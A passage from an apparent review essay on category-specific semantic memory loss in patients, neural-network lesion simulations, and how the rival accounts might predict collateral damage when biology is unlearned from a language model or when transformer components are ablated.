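| Lion | Eyes, legs, fur, breathes, eats | Mane |
| Camel | Eyes, legs, fur, breathes, eats | Hump |
| Saw | Handle, fits in the hand | Toothed blade, cuts wood |
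| Hammer | Handle, fits in the hand | Heavy head, drives nails |
| Screwdriver | Handle, fits in the hand | Narrow tip, turns screws |
| Paintbrush | Handle, fits in the hand | Bristles, spreads paint |

Suppose damage removes the distinguishing features from each category one at a time. Two items become indistinguishable when they have the same remaining features.

| Removed from animals | Removed from tools | Indistinguishable animals | Indistinguishable tools |
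|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Cuts wood | None | None |
| Spots as well | Drives nails as well | Tiger and leopard | None |
| Mane as well | Turns screws as well | Tiger, leopard and lion | None |
| Hump as well | Spreads paint as well | All four | None |
| None left to remove | Toothed blade and heavy head as well | All four | Saw and hammer |
| None left to remove | Narrow tip and bristles as well | All four | All four |

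This order of removal favours the tools, because each keeps one distinguishing feature for as long as possible. Tools would also have an advantage if the damage were random. If each distinguishing feature independently has a 50 per cent chance of being lost, an animal loses its single distinguishing feature half the time, and a tool loses both of its own a quarter of the time.

Tools also benefit from correlations between their distinctive features. A toothed blade goes with cutting wood, so if the damage has only weakened the knowledge of what a saw does, the blade can help reactivate it. No other feature in the list can do this for a tiger's stripes, since all four animals have fur and legs. Someone with this damage would know that a tiger is an animal with fur but not which animal, much as J.B.R. knew that a daffodil is a plant.

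### Which category should fail first?

The lists follow Helen Moss, Lorraine Tyler and their colleagues' version of the account. They hold that an artefact's distinguishing features are closely tied to its use, while few other features reliably occur with those of a living thing. Damage should therefore impair knowledge of living things first. Knowledge of artefacts should suffer more only when the damage is so severe that little remains except the most widely shared features, because living things have more of these.

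In *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage*, Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998) developed a network that led to the opposite prediction. It kept perceptual and functional features in different places but had no separate places for categories. In this network, artefacts suffer first, for two reasons. A larger share of their features are distinguishing (two out of four for the saw, one out of six for the tiger), so a little random damage is more likely to hit a distinguishing feature. Living things also have many correlated features, which can make up for small losses. With heavier damage, too few of these features remain to support one another, and many living things fail together.

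The two versions differ on whether a living thing's correlated features also protect its distinguishing ones. A tiger's legs and eyes might help to reactivate its stripes, as Devlin and colleagues' version requires, or they might help to reactivate only the features that every animal has.

Lists of features that people produced for 93 concepts do not settle the matter. Greer and colleagues report that living things had an average of 17.7 features, of which 13.7 were shared by at least three concepts. Artefacts had 11.3, of which 7.5 were shared, so both kinds of thing had about four distinguishing features each. The researchers also counted pairs of features that tended to occur together. Both features were distinguishing in 20 per cent of these pairs for artefacts and 12 per cent for living things, which favours Moss and Tyler's version. But living things had far more such pairs, 4,070 against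 1,612, and therefore more pairs of distinguishing features, roughly 480 against 320.

Greer and colleagues, who included Moss and Tyler, then tested their version with networks that had to reproduce the features of 48 animals and 48 objects after passing them through a layer of 50 hidden units. They trained ten networks, damaged each five times by cutting connections at random, and took whichever of the 96 items was closest to the output as the network's answer. The networks identified animals less accurately than objects until 80 per cent of the connections were gone. At 90 per cent, they identified animals more accurately, a small but statistically reliable difference.

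The crossover fits the prediction, but the training items exaggerated the difference that was supposed to cause it. Pairs of distinguishing features made up 36 per cent of the correlated pairs for objects and under 3 per cent for animals, a much wider gap than in people's lists.

The result also depended on the scoring. The networks always had to give an answer, whereas patients often say they don't know. When the researchers rejected answers too far from every item, a moderate distance limit made the crossover stronger. With a stricter limit, the networks did worse on objects than on animals at every level of damage. The same damaged networks could therefore appear to have lost either category, depending on how close an answer had to be to count.

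### What happens in patients

*'Two Eyes of a See-through'* (Moss, Tyler and colleagues, 1998) describes a patient, R.C., who largely fits the pattern that Moss and Tyler's version predicts. He had trouble telling one living thing from another but could still group them by what they have in common. When he defined words or judged statements about them, he knew the shared properties of living things better than the distinguishing ones, while the reverse was true for nonliving things.

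J.B.R. took a more direct test at 41, eighteen years after his illness. In Davis, Moss and colleagues' *Spot the difference*, he heard a word, saw a photograph for half a second, and pressed a button to show whether the two matched. Some mismatched pairs were closely related, such as "lion" with a picture of a tiger. Others were more distant members of the same broad category, such as "rabbit" with a tiger, or came from different categories, such as "truck" with a tiger.

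| Mismatched pair | J.B.R.'s errors, living things | J.B.R.'s errors, artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Close relatives | 68% | 45% |
| Distant members of the same category | 68% | 0% |
| Different categories | Few | Few |

J.B.R. could tell a truck from a tiger, for which shared features are enough, but he often accepted a rabbit as a tiger. Task difficulty does not explain the result, because 48 healthy people were slower with artefacts than with living things on both the close and the distant pairs. J.B.R. also confused closely related artefacts, such as a trowel and a spade, nearly half the time, so his knowledge of artefacts was less intact than his scores on most other tests suggest. The difference between the categories for close pairs was not statistically significant.

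*Are living and non-living category-specific deficits* (1998), the report on I.W., offers a similar explanation for such errors. I.W. had poor visual knowledge but no special loss of knowledge about living things. The report proposes that when identifying features disappear and correlated ones remain, each member of a category comes to resemble the typical member. A rabbit and a tiger would then both resemble an average four-legged animal.

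The order in which categories fail is harder to test. Alzheimer's disease seems suitable for this because its damage is widespread and gets worse over time. Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1997) found that patients whose naming was less impaired did worse with artefacts, while more severely impaired patients did worse with living things, as Devlin and colleagues' version predicts. However, Garrard, Patterson and colleagues (*Category specific semantic loss in dementia of Alzheimer's type*, 1998) and Zannino and colleagues (2002) looked for this link with severity in larger groups and did not find it.

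Patients' wrong answers offer some support for the other version. Greer and colleagues cite A.A., a woman with a progressive language disorder whom researchers tested four times over two years. When she misnamed living things, she gave names from the right category until the last session, but with artefacts she occasionally gave names from other categories throughout. The network made the same kinds of error, but one patient is weak evidence for a general order of loss.

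Severity alone cannot explain the opposite patterns of J.B.R. and V.E.R. in either version, because each did better than the other on one category. The location or kind of damage probably matters too.

### The hub-and-spoke model

Researchers can use a family of networks called the hub-and-spoke model to vary the kind of damage while keeping its location the same. Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues introduced the model in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (2004) and traced the idea to the neurologist Carl Wernicke, who proposed in 1900 that the concept of a rose consists of linked memories of how it looks and feels, together with links to the word.

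Each "spoke" in the model is a layer of units that handles one kind of information. One represents what things look like, and another represents their names and what people say about them. The spokes communicate only through a central layer, the hub, which is meant to correspond to the anterior (front) temporal lobes. No unit in the hub stands for a particular feature or category.

During training, the network receives one kind of information about a thing and has to produce the rest. Things with similar features come to have similar patterns of activity in the hub, so a canary's pattern is closer to a robin's than to a hammer's. To simulate naming a picture of a canary, the researchers switch on the visual units for a canary. Activity passes to the hub, on to the verbal units and back again, and every unit keeps adjusting to the signals it receives until the pattern of activity stops changing.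 This stable pattern is called an attractor because the network reaches it from many similar starting points.

The researchers designed the model to explain semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the anterior temporal lobes on both sides. Patients lose general knowledge of every kind, whether tested with words or pictures, but they still speak fluently and remember recent events well. They keep general facts longer than specific ones, and may call many different animals by one familiar name. If every concept depends on the hub, damage there should affect all categories.

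### Two diseases, one region

Herpes simplex encephalitis and semantic dementia both damage the left and right anterior temporal lobes. Nearly half of all published cases in which knowledge of living things suffered more come from herpes simplex encephalitis, but of 30 people with semantic dementia who had taken properly controlled tests, only one did worse with living things than with man-made ones. Lambon Ralph and colleagues, whose 2007 experiment on cut and distorted connections was described earlier, tried to explain why similar damage has such different effects.

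They compared seven people with each disease. The groups scored similarly on word-picture matching, averaging 90 per cent after encephalitis and 86 per cent in semantic dementia, so neither was much more impaired overall. Both groups then named pictures of animals and artefacts that were matched for familiarity and word frequency.

| | Animals named | Artefacts named |
|---|---|---|
| Encephalitis, short test | 72% | 93% |
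| Semantic dementia, short test | 48% | 44% |
| Encephalitis, longer test | 61% | 83% |
| Semantic dementia, longer test (four patients) | 45% | 40% |

On the longer test, six of the seven encephalitis patients did significantly worse with animals, and none of the four with semantic dementia did.

The researchers then trained a hub-and-spoke network on 30 living and 30 man-made things, with each set divided into six groups of five. The living groups shared many features with one another, as dogs and birds do, whereas the man-made groups shared few, as cars and boats do. To simulate semantic dementia, the researchers cut random connections into, out of and within the hub. To simulate encephalitis, they kept the same connections but added a random positive or negative amount to each weight. They chose the amount of damage so that the network's word-picture matching was close to each patient's,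 and then tested its naming. Cutting connections impaired naming about equally in both categories. Adding noise impaired the naming of animals more than that of man-made things, and the difference was about as large as in the patients.

Lambon Ralph and colleagues explain the difference by how each kind of damage affects the signals. Noise leaves them strong but slightly distorts them. The patterns for a fox and a dog are so close that a small distortion can turn one into the other, whereas a car's pattern is too far from a boat's for that to happen easily. Cutting connections mainly weakens the signals, which they call dimming. A weakened signal for an animal may still reach the broad region that all animals share, then settle on the wrong animal. A weakened signal for an artefact may not get close enough to any attractor to produce a name. Cutting connections therefore causes different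 kinds of errors in the two categories, but about the same number.

The researchers admit that they chose noise because they expected it to produce the pattern seen after encephalitis, so this match does not count for much by itself. They went on to check three further predictions:

- For the same level of comprehension, people with semantic dementia should name fewer things. They did, though this was already apparent in the naming scores above.
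- After encephalitis, more errors should be names of similar things, such as "dog" for a fox. In semantic dementia, more should be missing answers or broad ones, such as "animal". The patients' errors fitted this prediction when the researchers compared patients with similar overall accuracy.
- The encephalitis patients' advantage for artefacts should shrink when they have to give specific names, such as "kingfisher" or "Rolls-Royce", because makes of car are as similar to one another as kinds of bird. The patients gave 28 per cent of the specific animal names and 34 per cent of the specific artefact names, a difference that was not significant.

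The last result is the most informative, and it led Lambon Ralph and colleagues to conclude that these patients have a severe difficulty in telling similar things apart rather than a true category-specific impairment. J.B.R.'s trouble with trowels and spades fits this conclusion. Seven patients with low scores provide little power to detect a small remaining difference, but one of them, J.F., named exactly half the items in each category, so low scores do not explain every case. The conclusion is also hard to extend to E.W., who did badly with animals but normally with everything else. The researchers say that they did not set out to explain every pattern in single cases.

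They also acknowledge that the two diseases do not damage exactly the same areas. Encephalitis affects the inner side of the temporal lobes somewhat more and often reaches the frontal lobes. Nobody has shown that infected brain tissue behaves like a network with noisy weights, or that shrinking tissue behaves like one with missing connections.

### The same damage after different training

Guest and colleagues tested whether the same kind of damage would have the same effects in networks trained on slightly different descriptions of the world. They used two training sets, each with 48 items: eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, tools, vehicles and household objects. Each item had 216 binary features, of which 40 were for names, 64 for appearance and 112 for verbal descriptions.

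One set, called the software set here, came with publicly available software for the hub-and-spoke model. Guest and colleagues generated the other, the template set, from probabilities that Rogers and colleagues had published in 2004. For instance, one visual feature had an 80 per cent chance of appearing in any bird or mammal and was absent from all vehicles, tools, household objects and fruits. In both sets, items were most similar to others in their own category, and animals had more features than artefacts. But birds and mammals had about 42 features each in the software set and only about 36 in the template set, while artefacts had nearly the same number in both.

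The researchers trained 20 networks on each set, starting from different random weights. They then damaged every network in four ways, at increasing levels of severity and ten times at each level:

- They cut up to half of the connections at random.
- They added random noise to every weight, up to a maximum of 1 in either direction.
- They removed hub units at random, from none to all of them.
- They multiplied every weight by the same number, between 0.75 and 0.55, which makes all signals weaker.

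In each test, the network received an item's visual features for two cycles and then ran for five more without them. Its answer was the most active name unit, if that unit's activity was above 0.5. Before damage, the networks named the items almost perfectly.

Guest and colleagues plotted accuracy against the amount of damage, with one curve for animals and one for artefacts, and measured the area between the curves. The area is positive if artefacts survived better and negative if animals did. The table gives the 95 per cent confidence intervals. Where an interval includes zero, they found no reliable difference. Each kind of damage has its own scale of severity, so the areas are easier to compare across a row than down a column.

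| Kind of damage | Software set | Template set |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | −0.001 to +0.007: no reliable difference | −0.022 to −0.016: artefacts worse |
| Adding noise to weights | +0.068 to +0.079: animals worse | +0.014 to +0.026: animals worse |
| Removing hub units | +0.001 to +0.014: animals slightly worse | −0.019 to −0.006: artefacts worse |
| Scaling weights down | +0.007 to +0.014: animals worse | −0.017 to −0.011: artefacts worse |

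The software set reproduced the 2007 result, in which cutting connections caused a general loss and noise harmed animals more. With the template set, noise again harmed animals more, but cutting harmed artefacts more, as in V.E.R. and Y.O.T. rather than in semantic dementia. So for three of the four kinds of damage, the training set affected which category suffered more, or whether either did.

To check that the results did not depend on one template set, the researchers generated 19 more sets from the same probabilities and trained one network on each of the 20. Cutting connections still tended to harm artefacts more than animals, and noise still tended to do the reverse. The average effects of removing units and of scaling weights were small compared with the variation between sets, so those two results are less certain. For the original template set, changing the length of training or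 the learning rate made no important difference.

When Guest and colleagues gave the animals in the template set about as many features as those in the software set, the results resembled the software set's. The extra features had therefore removed the animals' advantage after connections were cut. This is a problem for a simple form of the correlated-structure account, in which a richer set of features always gives more protection. To get equal losses from cut connections, as in semantic dementia, the designer has to balance how many features animals have against how easily they are confused.

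These experiments also weaken the explanation based on dimmed and distorted signals. In a trained network, some connections excite the next unit and others inhibit it. Guest and colleagues found that 43 to 54 per cent of the weights in each group of connections were positive, so random cuts removed inhibition about as often as excitation and did not necessarily dim the activity. Scaling down all the weights is closer to dimming and should have affected both categories equally, but it did not with either set. The paper's later discussion mentions only a greater loss for artefacts after scaling, but the confidence intervals show the opposite for the software set.

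Crowding among the animals' attractors does not explain the difference between the training sets either. The animals' patterns in the hub were closer together than the artefacts' patterns by about the same amount in both sets. A simpler network, which had no attractors because activity flowed in only one direction, was also sensitive to the kind of damage.

These results do not show that Lambon Ralph and colleagues' simulation was wrong. Their network learned 60 items that belonged to neither of these sets, and they matched the severity of its damage to individual patients. But their result depends on both a particular kind of damage and a particular description of animals and artefacts, and feature lists from volunteers do not determine that description precisely enough. The 2004 and 2007 training items both drew on the same lists.

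The kind of damage does not always matter either. In a second experiment, Guest and colleagues used a network that Botvinick and Plaut had designed to carry out everyday routines step by step, in this case making tea and coffee. They trained 12 copies and compared the four kinds of damage above and a fifth, noise in the units' activity. All except scaling caused the same pattern of errors. Moderately damaged networks tended to leave out a stage when making coffee and to add an unwanted one when making tea. Only the coffee routine included adding cream, so the networks were probably slipping from one learned routine into the other.

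### Categories from learning and connections

If both the place of damage and the training matter, a model should include more of the brain's connections. Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers (2017) built such a model in *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders*. They combined 49 brain-imaging studies to find areas that respond differently to animals and artefacts, and traced the fibres between the relevant areas in 24 healthy people. They then gave a network the same layout, with layers for what things look like, words, what things are used for and how people handle them, and a hub in the position of the anterior temporal lobes.

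Fifteen networks were trained on 24 animals and 24 tools. No layer was reserved for either category, but after training some layers responded more to one than to the other. Layers with strong connections to information about use and handling responded more to tools. Part of the visual layer came to respond more to animals because the neighbouring part had become more involved with tools. These differences were graded, so most units still helped represent both categories, and the hub was used for both.

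Chen and colleagues also trained networks without any visual information, to simulate blindness from birth. The preferences for tools remained in the same layers, because they depended on action rather than sight. The preference for animals in the visual layer disappeared. This could explain some of the findings in blind people without assuming inborn circuits for each category.

Cutting connections around the hub impaired both categories, while cutting those between the middle of the temporal lobe and the lower parietal lobe impaired tools more, because tools depended on information about use. The gap was modest, as it was in a study of 30 people after surgeons removed tumours from their temporal lobes. These patients named 2 to 21 per cent fewer nonliving things than living ones. Different locations of damage could therefore explain the opposite patterns of J.B.R. and V.E.R., which severity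 alone could not.

Chen and colleagues replaced the 2007 explanation for encephalitis. They cut the same hub connections as for semantic dementia but then retrained the network, because encephalitis does its damage quickly and patients usually have months or years to recover before testing. The network did only slightly worse with animals than with tools before retraining, but substantially worse afterwards. Tools recovered better because the intact layers for use and handling could support relearning. Animals lacked that support, and the damaged hub separated their similar patterns poorly.

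On this view, the same lesion can cause a general loss at first and a category-specific one later. In the network, retraining widened the gap between the categories after severe damage but narrowed it after mild damage. Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in 19 published encephalitis cases, using the time between illness and testing as a measure of relearning. They found it in those cases but not in patients with other conditions. Among four encephalitis patients whom researchers had tested more than once, the gap also shrank in the two with milder impairments and grew in the two with more severe ones.

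This is better evidence than a match to results the researchers already knew. But time since illness is only a rough measure of how much a patient has relearned, and journals tend to publish the patients with the largest gaps. Chen and colleagues also tried a variant in which the damage cut more of the hub's connections on the outer side, where they think encephalitis may do more harm. This variant produced a larger gap after retraining, and some gap even before it. The location of the damage and relearning may therefore both contribute to the gap.

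The network specialised through training, but its designers still influenced which category would depend on which connections. They gave tools features for use and handling and gave animals none. They also made one side of the visual layer learn its links with action faster than the other, in line with what they knew of the brain. Because the network was not trained on fruit or vegetables, it cannot show why some patients lose their knowledge of animals and others lose their knowledge of plant foods.

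## What do the rival accounts predict for a network that loses one capability?

Suppose a developer wants to remove detailed biology from a language model, such as how a virus enters a cell, and keep everything else. The rival explanations of J.B.R.'s losses suggest different answers about which other subjects the model would get worse at. Their supporters wrote about brains, or about small networks used as models of brains, and made no predictions about language models, so the predictions below are inferences by analogy. An account could be right about patients and wrong about language models, or the reverse.

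Wybitul and colleagues' design suits such a test. Their forget set, the biology articles in English Wikipedia, makes up about 3.7 per cent of the training text. The retain set is everything else except adjacent subjects, such as medicine and chemistry. After the removal, a researcher can compute the rise in loss, Δℓ, for each subject and test which property of a subject best predicts that rise.

The researcher also has to decide how much biology to remove, because a strong enough intervention harms every capability. Wybitul and colleagues stop once the model predicts biology texts slightly worse than a model that never trained on them, since any further rise in loss reflects general deterioration. They compare models at a Δℓ of 0.4 on biology. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word falls by about a third (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67).

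### Damage that follows a kind of information

On the sensory-functional account, J.B.R. lost mainly one kind of information, and the categories that relied on it most suffered most. By analogy, removing biology from a network should harm its performance on any subject that relies on the same kind of information, even outside biology. For example, much of detailed biology concerns the structure of molecules, as do the chemistry of plastics and passages about dyes in a history of textiles, so the network should get worse at those too.

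Suppose the removal destroys half of the model's information about molecular structure, and that 60 per cent of chemistry questions, 30 per cent of medical questions and 5 per cent of history questions depend on that information. The direct losses would then be 30, 15 and 2.5 per cent.

In a patient, however, illness destroys a kind of information, and a category suffers as a result. A developer targets the category, so the prediction holds only if the procedure weakens the shared information itself. If it instead cuts the links between biological terms and that information, much as names lost their connection to intact knowledge in one of Farah and McClelland's experiments, the network would keep its ability in chemistry.

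To test the prediction, researchers would sort questions by subject and by kind of information before the removal. The prediction gains support if the model gets worse at questions about molecules than at equally difficult questions about other things, even in subjects far from biology. It fails if the model loses its knowledge of molecular biology but still answers molecular questions in materials science as well as it answers other questions in that subject.

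### Damage to close neighbours

On the correlated-structure account, items that differ from their neighbours in only a few features are most at risk. Researchers can treat the network's pattern of activity for each item as a point in space. If an item's nearest competitor is at a distance *g*, and damage shifts the item's pattern straight towards that competitor, the network gives the wrong answer once the shift exceeds *g*/2. Measles and rubella, two infections with similar rashes, would have a small *g*, so even a small shift could make the network mistake one for the other.

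The account depends on how similar items are, whatever their subject, so damage spread evenly over a network should also make it confuse similar makes of car. But unlearning targets biology and probably causes larger shifts near it. The worst collateral damage should therefore affect items that are both similar to one another and close to biology, such as related infections.

Wybitul and colleagues measure how close two subjects are inside a model. They represent each passage as a point by averaging the final layer's activity over the passage and scaling the result to a standard length. They then use three statistical measures to assess how well separated the two subjects' points are. Testing this prediction would require similar measurements for individual items, taken before the removal.

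Those distances should predict which items the model gets wrong. Its wrong answers should mostly be close neighbours of the right ones, and like J.B.R., it should usually still identify the broad class. The prediction fails if the model does no worse on items with close neighbours than on isolated items that are equally common in the training text.

### Clean removal from a separate part

Caramazza and Shelton attribute the brain's separate systems to natural selection, but language models did not evolve that way. The domain-specific account therefore gives no reason to expect an ordinary model to have a separate part for biology. By analogy, biology should be cleanly removable only if a designer has built such a part or training has produced one. Ablating that part should then leave chemistry almost unharmed but remove every kind of biological knowledge, just as E.W. had lost every kind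 of knowledge about animals.

A fair test applies the same removal procedure, with the same texts, to two models, only one of which has a separate part for biology. The result supports the prediction if the model with the separate part loses biology cleanly and the ordinary one does not. The prediction fails if the ordinary model loses biology just as cleanly, or if the model with the separate part loses just as much chemistry.

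Someone who thinks clean removal requires a separate part could always explain clean removal from an ordinary model by saying that training must have built such a part. To prevent this, researchers would have to locate the part using one set of questions, then predict how ablating it would affect answers to another set.

### The method and the training data

The lesion simulations suggest that the result also depends on how a developer removes knowledge of biology and on the model's training data. Guest and colleagues found that cutting connections and adding noise could harm different categories, and that changing the training items could reverse the result. Unlearning procedures, of which Wybitul and colleagues use three, differ from one another at least as much as those two kinds of damage do.

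Weighted Gradient Ascent adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

total = ℓ(retain) − λ × ℓ\*(forget)

ℓ(retain) is the loss on the retain set, and ℓ\*(forget) is the loss on biology with extra weight on words the model predicts confidently. λ sets how strongly the procedure works to remove knowledge of biology.

Weight Divergence Regularization doesn't use the biology texts at all. It trains on the retain set and rewards the model for moving its weights away from their original values:

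total = ℓ(retain) − λ × (distance from the original weights)

The remaining method, RMU, acts on the model's internal activity at one layer. It pushes that activity in random directions when the model processes biology texts, and keeps it close to its original values when the model processes retain texts.

If the analogy holds, different procedures that remove the same amount of biology should harm the other subjects in different orders, and so should a single procedure applied to models trained on different mixtures of text. The effect of the mixture may have a human parallel, since Guest and colleagues cite arguments that some patients' unusual losses reflect what they were expert in before their illness.

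The way a network is damaged may not always matter. Guest and colleagues concluded that it does when categories differ in their training statistics, such as how many features their members have. The kind of damage made little difference in their tea and coffee network, where such statistics played no direct role. Unlearning procedures should therefore differ most in their effects among subjects whose texts differ most in these statistics.

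Guest and colleagues also describe a "credit assignment problem", in which a model behaves like a patient but its design, its training items or the kind of damage could be responsible. Researchers can separate these influences by changing one at a time. For example, they could apply all three procedures to models trained on two mixtures of text and repeat each combination several times. The prediction is supported if the order in which performance on different subjects declines varies more between combinations than between repeats of the same one, and it fails if the order stays the same throughout.

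### Questions on which the accounts disagree

Poor overall results in chemistry would do little to separate the accounts, because chemistry is close to biology and also relies on information about molecules. Narrower questions separate them better. This table assumes that the removal has damaged information about molecules. Its last column applies to a model from which researchers have ablated a separate biology part.

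| Question | Sensory-functional account | Correlated-structure account | Domain-specific account |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do the molecules in a plastic link together? | Worse | Little change | Little change |
| Is this rash measles or rubella? | Little change | Worse | Little change |
| Which mammals hibernate? | Partly spared | Broad facts spared, fine distinctions lost | Lost |

### Natural damage and deliberate removal

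The analogy could fail for several reasons. One is that the blood supply largely determines where a stroke damages the brain. *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* found that the main patterns of damage in people with speech disorders after a stroke closely resemble the layout of the blood vessels. Abilities that fail together may therefore depend on separate brain regions that are supplied by the same artery.

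Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, examined how far the pattern of stroke damage can mislead researchers. They used brain scans of 581 people with strokes and invented a deficit that usually followed damage to either of two chosen areas. The standard method, which tests each point in the brain separately for a link with the deficit, placed the centre of the critical region in a different lobe from either area. Adding more patients would not correct this error, because their strokes would follow the same blood vessels.

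This weakens the evidence for the sensory-functional prediction, which rests partly on the categories that patients lose together, such as animals and gemstones in J.B.R.'s case. He had encephalitis rather than a stroke, but encephalitis also tends to damage particular sites. The evidence for the domain-specific prediction is weaker too, since a narrow loss may reflect the shape of the injury. Neither problem applies to ablation in a network.

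Illness also has no counterpart to a retain set. In Weighted Gradient Ascent, every step uses some biology text and some retain text, so the procedure repairs damage to performance on the retain set. Wybitul and colleagues never train on the adjacent set, so medicine and chemistry don't get this protection. Weight Divergence Regularization trains on neither chemistry nor biology, so the two are in the same position.

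The correlated-structure prediction is the most vulnerable to this difference. Subjects close to biology may degrade most because the retain set left them out, not because their items are easily confused. Researchers could check by running the procedure with and without chemistry in the retain set. If similar items still fail more often than isolated ones when chemistry is protected, the missing protection can't be the whole explanation.

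Training on the retain set could also hide damage that the sensory-functional account predicts. It may rebuild information about molecules wherever the retained subjects need it, so good scores on those subjects would not refute the account. Ablation without further training is a better test.

### Layout and experience

Position matters in a brain because nearby areas are easier to connect and more likely to suffer the same injury. In *Précis of White matter connectivity explains category-specific brain activation and impairment*, Chen (2019) argues that strongly connected regions influence each other and so come to respond to similar things. The paper cites a model by Plaut in which pressure to use short connections was enough to produce category-specific losses.

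The layers of a language model have an order, but the units within a layer have no meaningful position. Shuffling them while keeping each unit's connections would not change the model's answers. An ordinary model is therefore less likely to develop the separate parts that wiring may produce in a brain, so E.W.'s narrow loss is poor evidence of how cleanly such a model can lose its knowledge of biology. The sensory-functional prediction is also weaker, because the model may not store each kind of information in one place. Layout matters less to the correlated-structure account, which depends on how similar patterns of activity are rather than where they occur.

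Brains also keep learning after an injury. Much of the evidence for confusion between similar concepts comes from encephalitis patients. Relearning may explain part of their trouble with living things, as it did in Chen and colleagues' 2017 network. A language model tested immediately after an ablation might not show the same trouble with living things, even if the confusion account is right about patients.

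Relearning is not necessary for every category-specific loss. *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports an experiment that used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt one region of the brain. Depending on the region, the pulses caused either a general or a category-specific impairment in the same brain, with no injury to recover from. But the category-specific impairment was the opposite of J.B.R.'s loss of living things, so the experiment doesn't show that a loss like his can arise without relearning.

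The prediction about methods and training data is less vulnerable to these differences, because it comes from artificial networks. It is also easier to test in a language model than in people, since nobody has a record of everything J.B.R. had seen and read. Its main weakness is scale, because an effect that depends on the details of a small training set may average out in a large one. Guest and colleagues' semantic networks learned 48 items, whereas Wybitul and colleagues' models learned from about 3.7 billion words and pieces of words.

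### A model without senses

*Concepts, Control, and Context* (Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph, 2018) starts from the view that both verbal and nonverbal experience shape human concepts. A model trained only on text has no nonverbal experience, and it learns that tigers have stripes the same way it learns that they eat deer, by predicting words. The original division between visual and functional information therefore has no obvious counterpart in such a model, so the sensory-functional prediction needs a different way to divide information into kinds. The other predictions don't depend on the senses and apply to the model with little change.

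One option is to have people sort questions by subject, such as molecules, dates or causes. These groups are easy to understand, but the model may not organise its knowledge the same way. Farah and McClelland similarly wrote that a unit in their own network need not stand for a feature anyone could name.

Researchers could instead define kinds by the model's own components, so that two facts are of the same kind if ablating the same components harms both. This fits the model better but can make the prediction circular, because "the same kind of information" would then mean only "information that fails together". To avoid this, they would have to define the kinds by ablating components of the intact model, then use those kinds to predict what a different procedure, such as unlearning biology, will harm on new questions.

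## What happens when parts of an artificial network are damaged?

The rival accounts make predictions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, but most researchers who lesion modern networks have tested language or image recognition. Their experiments are still evidence about whether damage to part of a large network can cause a selective loss, and about how easily a general breakdown can be mistaken for one.

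### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads, and a feed-forward part. Each head's query and key matrices (grids of weights) determine which earlier words it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what information it passes on from them. The feed-forward part then processes each word separately. Both parts add their results to a running total that all later layers can use.

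In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each word to a few of them. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per layer for each word. An ordinary, or dense, model sends every word through the same feed-forward blocks.

### Ways of ablating a part

Zeroing a unit's activity is the simplest kind of ablation, but it can give later layers a value they have never received from that unit. If the activity normally stays between 4 and 6, those layers may fail because a zero is unfamiliar rather than because they lack information. Replacing the activity with its average, 5, avoids this problem and removes only what the unit conveyed about the current text. Researchers can also substitute the unit's activity from an unrelated text.

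The choice between setting a unit to zero and setting it to its average activity matters most when that average is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on tests of grammar. In five of the seven models, average activity was close to zero and the two methods caused almost the same pattern of losses, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.54.

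Other methods leave the damaged part active. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, overwrote the weights of chosen experts with random values, because injured brain tissue may stay active without working properly. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added noise by changing each affected weight *w* to

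*w* × (1 + ε)

where ε is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is severe damage. Even at the lowest setting, about 18 per cent of the affected weights change sign.

### An aphasia test for language models

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, examined whether damaged models lose language in similar ways. In five models of about a billion parameters each, they zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time. The damaged models then took the Text Aphasia Battery, which is adapted from a clinical test. They wrote connected text, answered questions about words and sentences, and repeated phrases. Another language model checked the 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms.

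Attention damage caused at least one symptom in 57 per cent of answers, and feed-forward damage did so in 59 per cent. Feed-forward damage more often led to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention damage caused relatively more trouble with fluency and the sounds of words. These differences in symptoms appeared in every model but were small, at most about 2 percentage points for any one symptom.

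The effects also depended on which layers were damaged. Several grammatical symptoms peaked after damage to the earliest layers, and several problems with meaning peaked after damage in the first half of the network. Problems with fluency and word sounds peaked after damage about 60 per cent of the way through. Damage to roughly the last 30 per cent of the layers had almost no effect.

Roll and colleagues then applied the same scoring to 6,000 human texts, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

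| Symptom | Human texts | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Speech with little content | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in humans and models. In a smaller set of texts labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of 255 model texts did. Some of the repetition occurred because the models were made to always choose the most likely next word, but the broader differences do not depend on repetition alone. Roll and colleagues concluded that aphasia reflects how the human brain in particular learns and processes language, since disrupting language in another system produces different symptoms. If so, the pattern of loss in patients may not reliably predict what a damaged language model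 will lose.

### Matching individual patients

Yang and colleagues found a closer resemblance on a narrower test. They asked LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts pictures as well as text, to name a standard set of 175 pictures. They sorted its responses into seven kinds: correct answers, failures to answer, invented words, and four kinds of wrong word. To damage the model, they added noise, varying its strength, the share of units affected and which of the 40 layers it damaged. They ran each of the 4,000 resulting combinations 50 times with different random choices.

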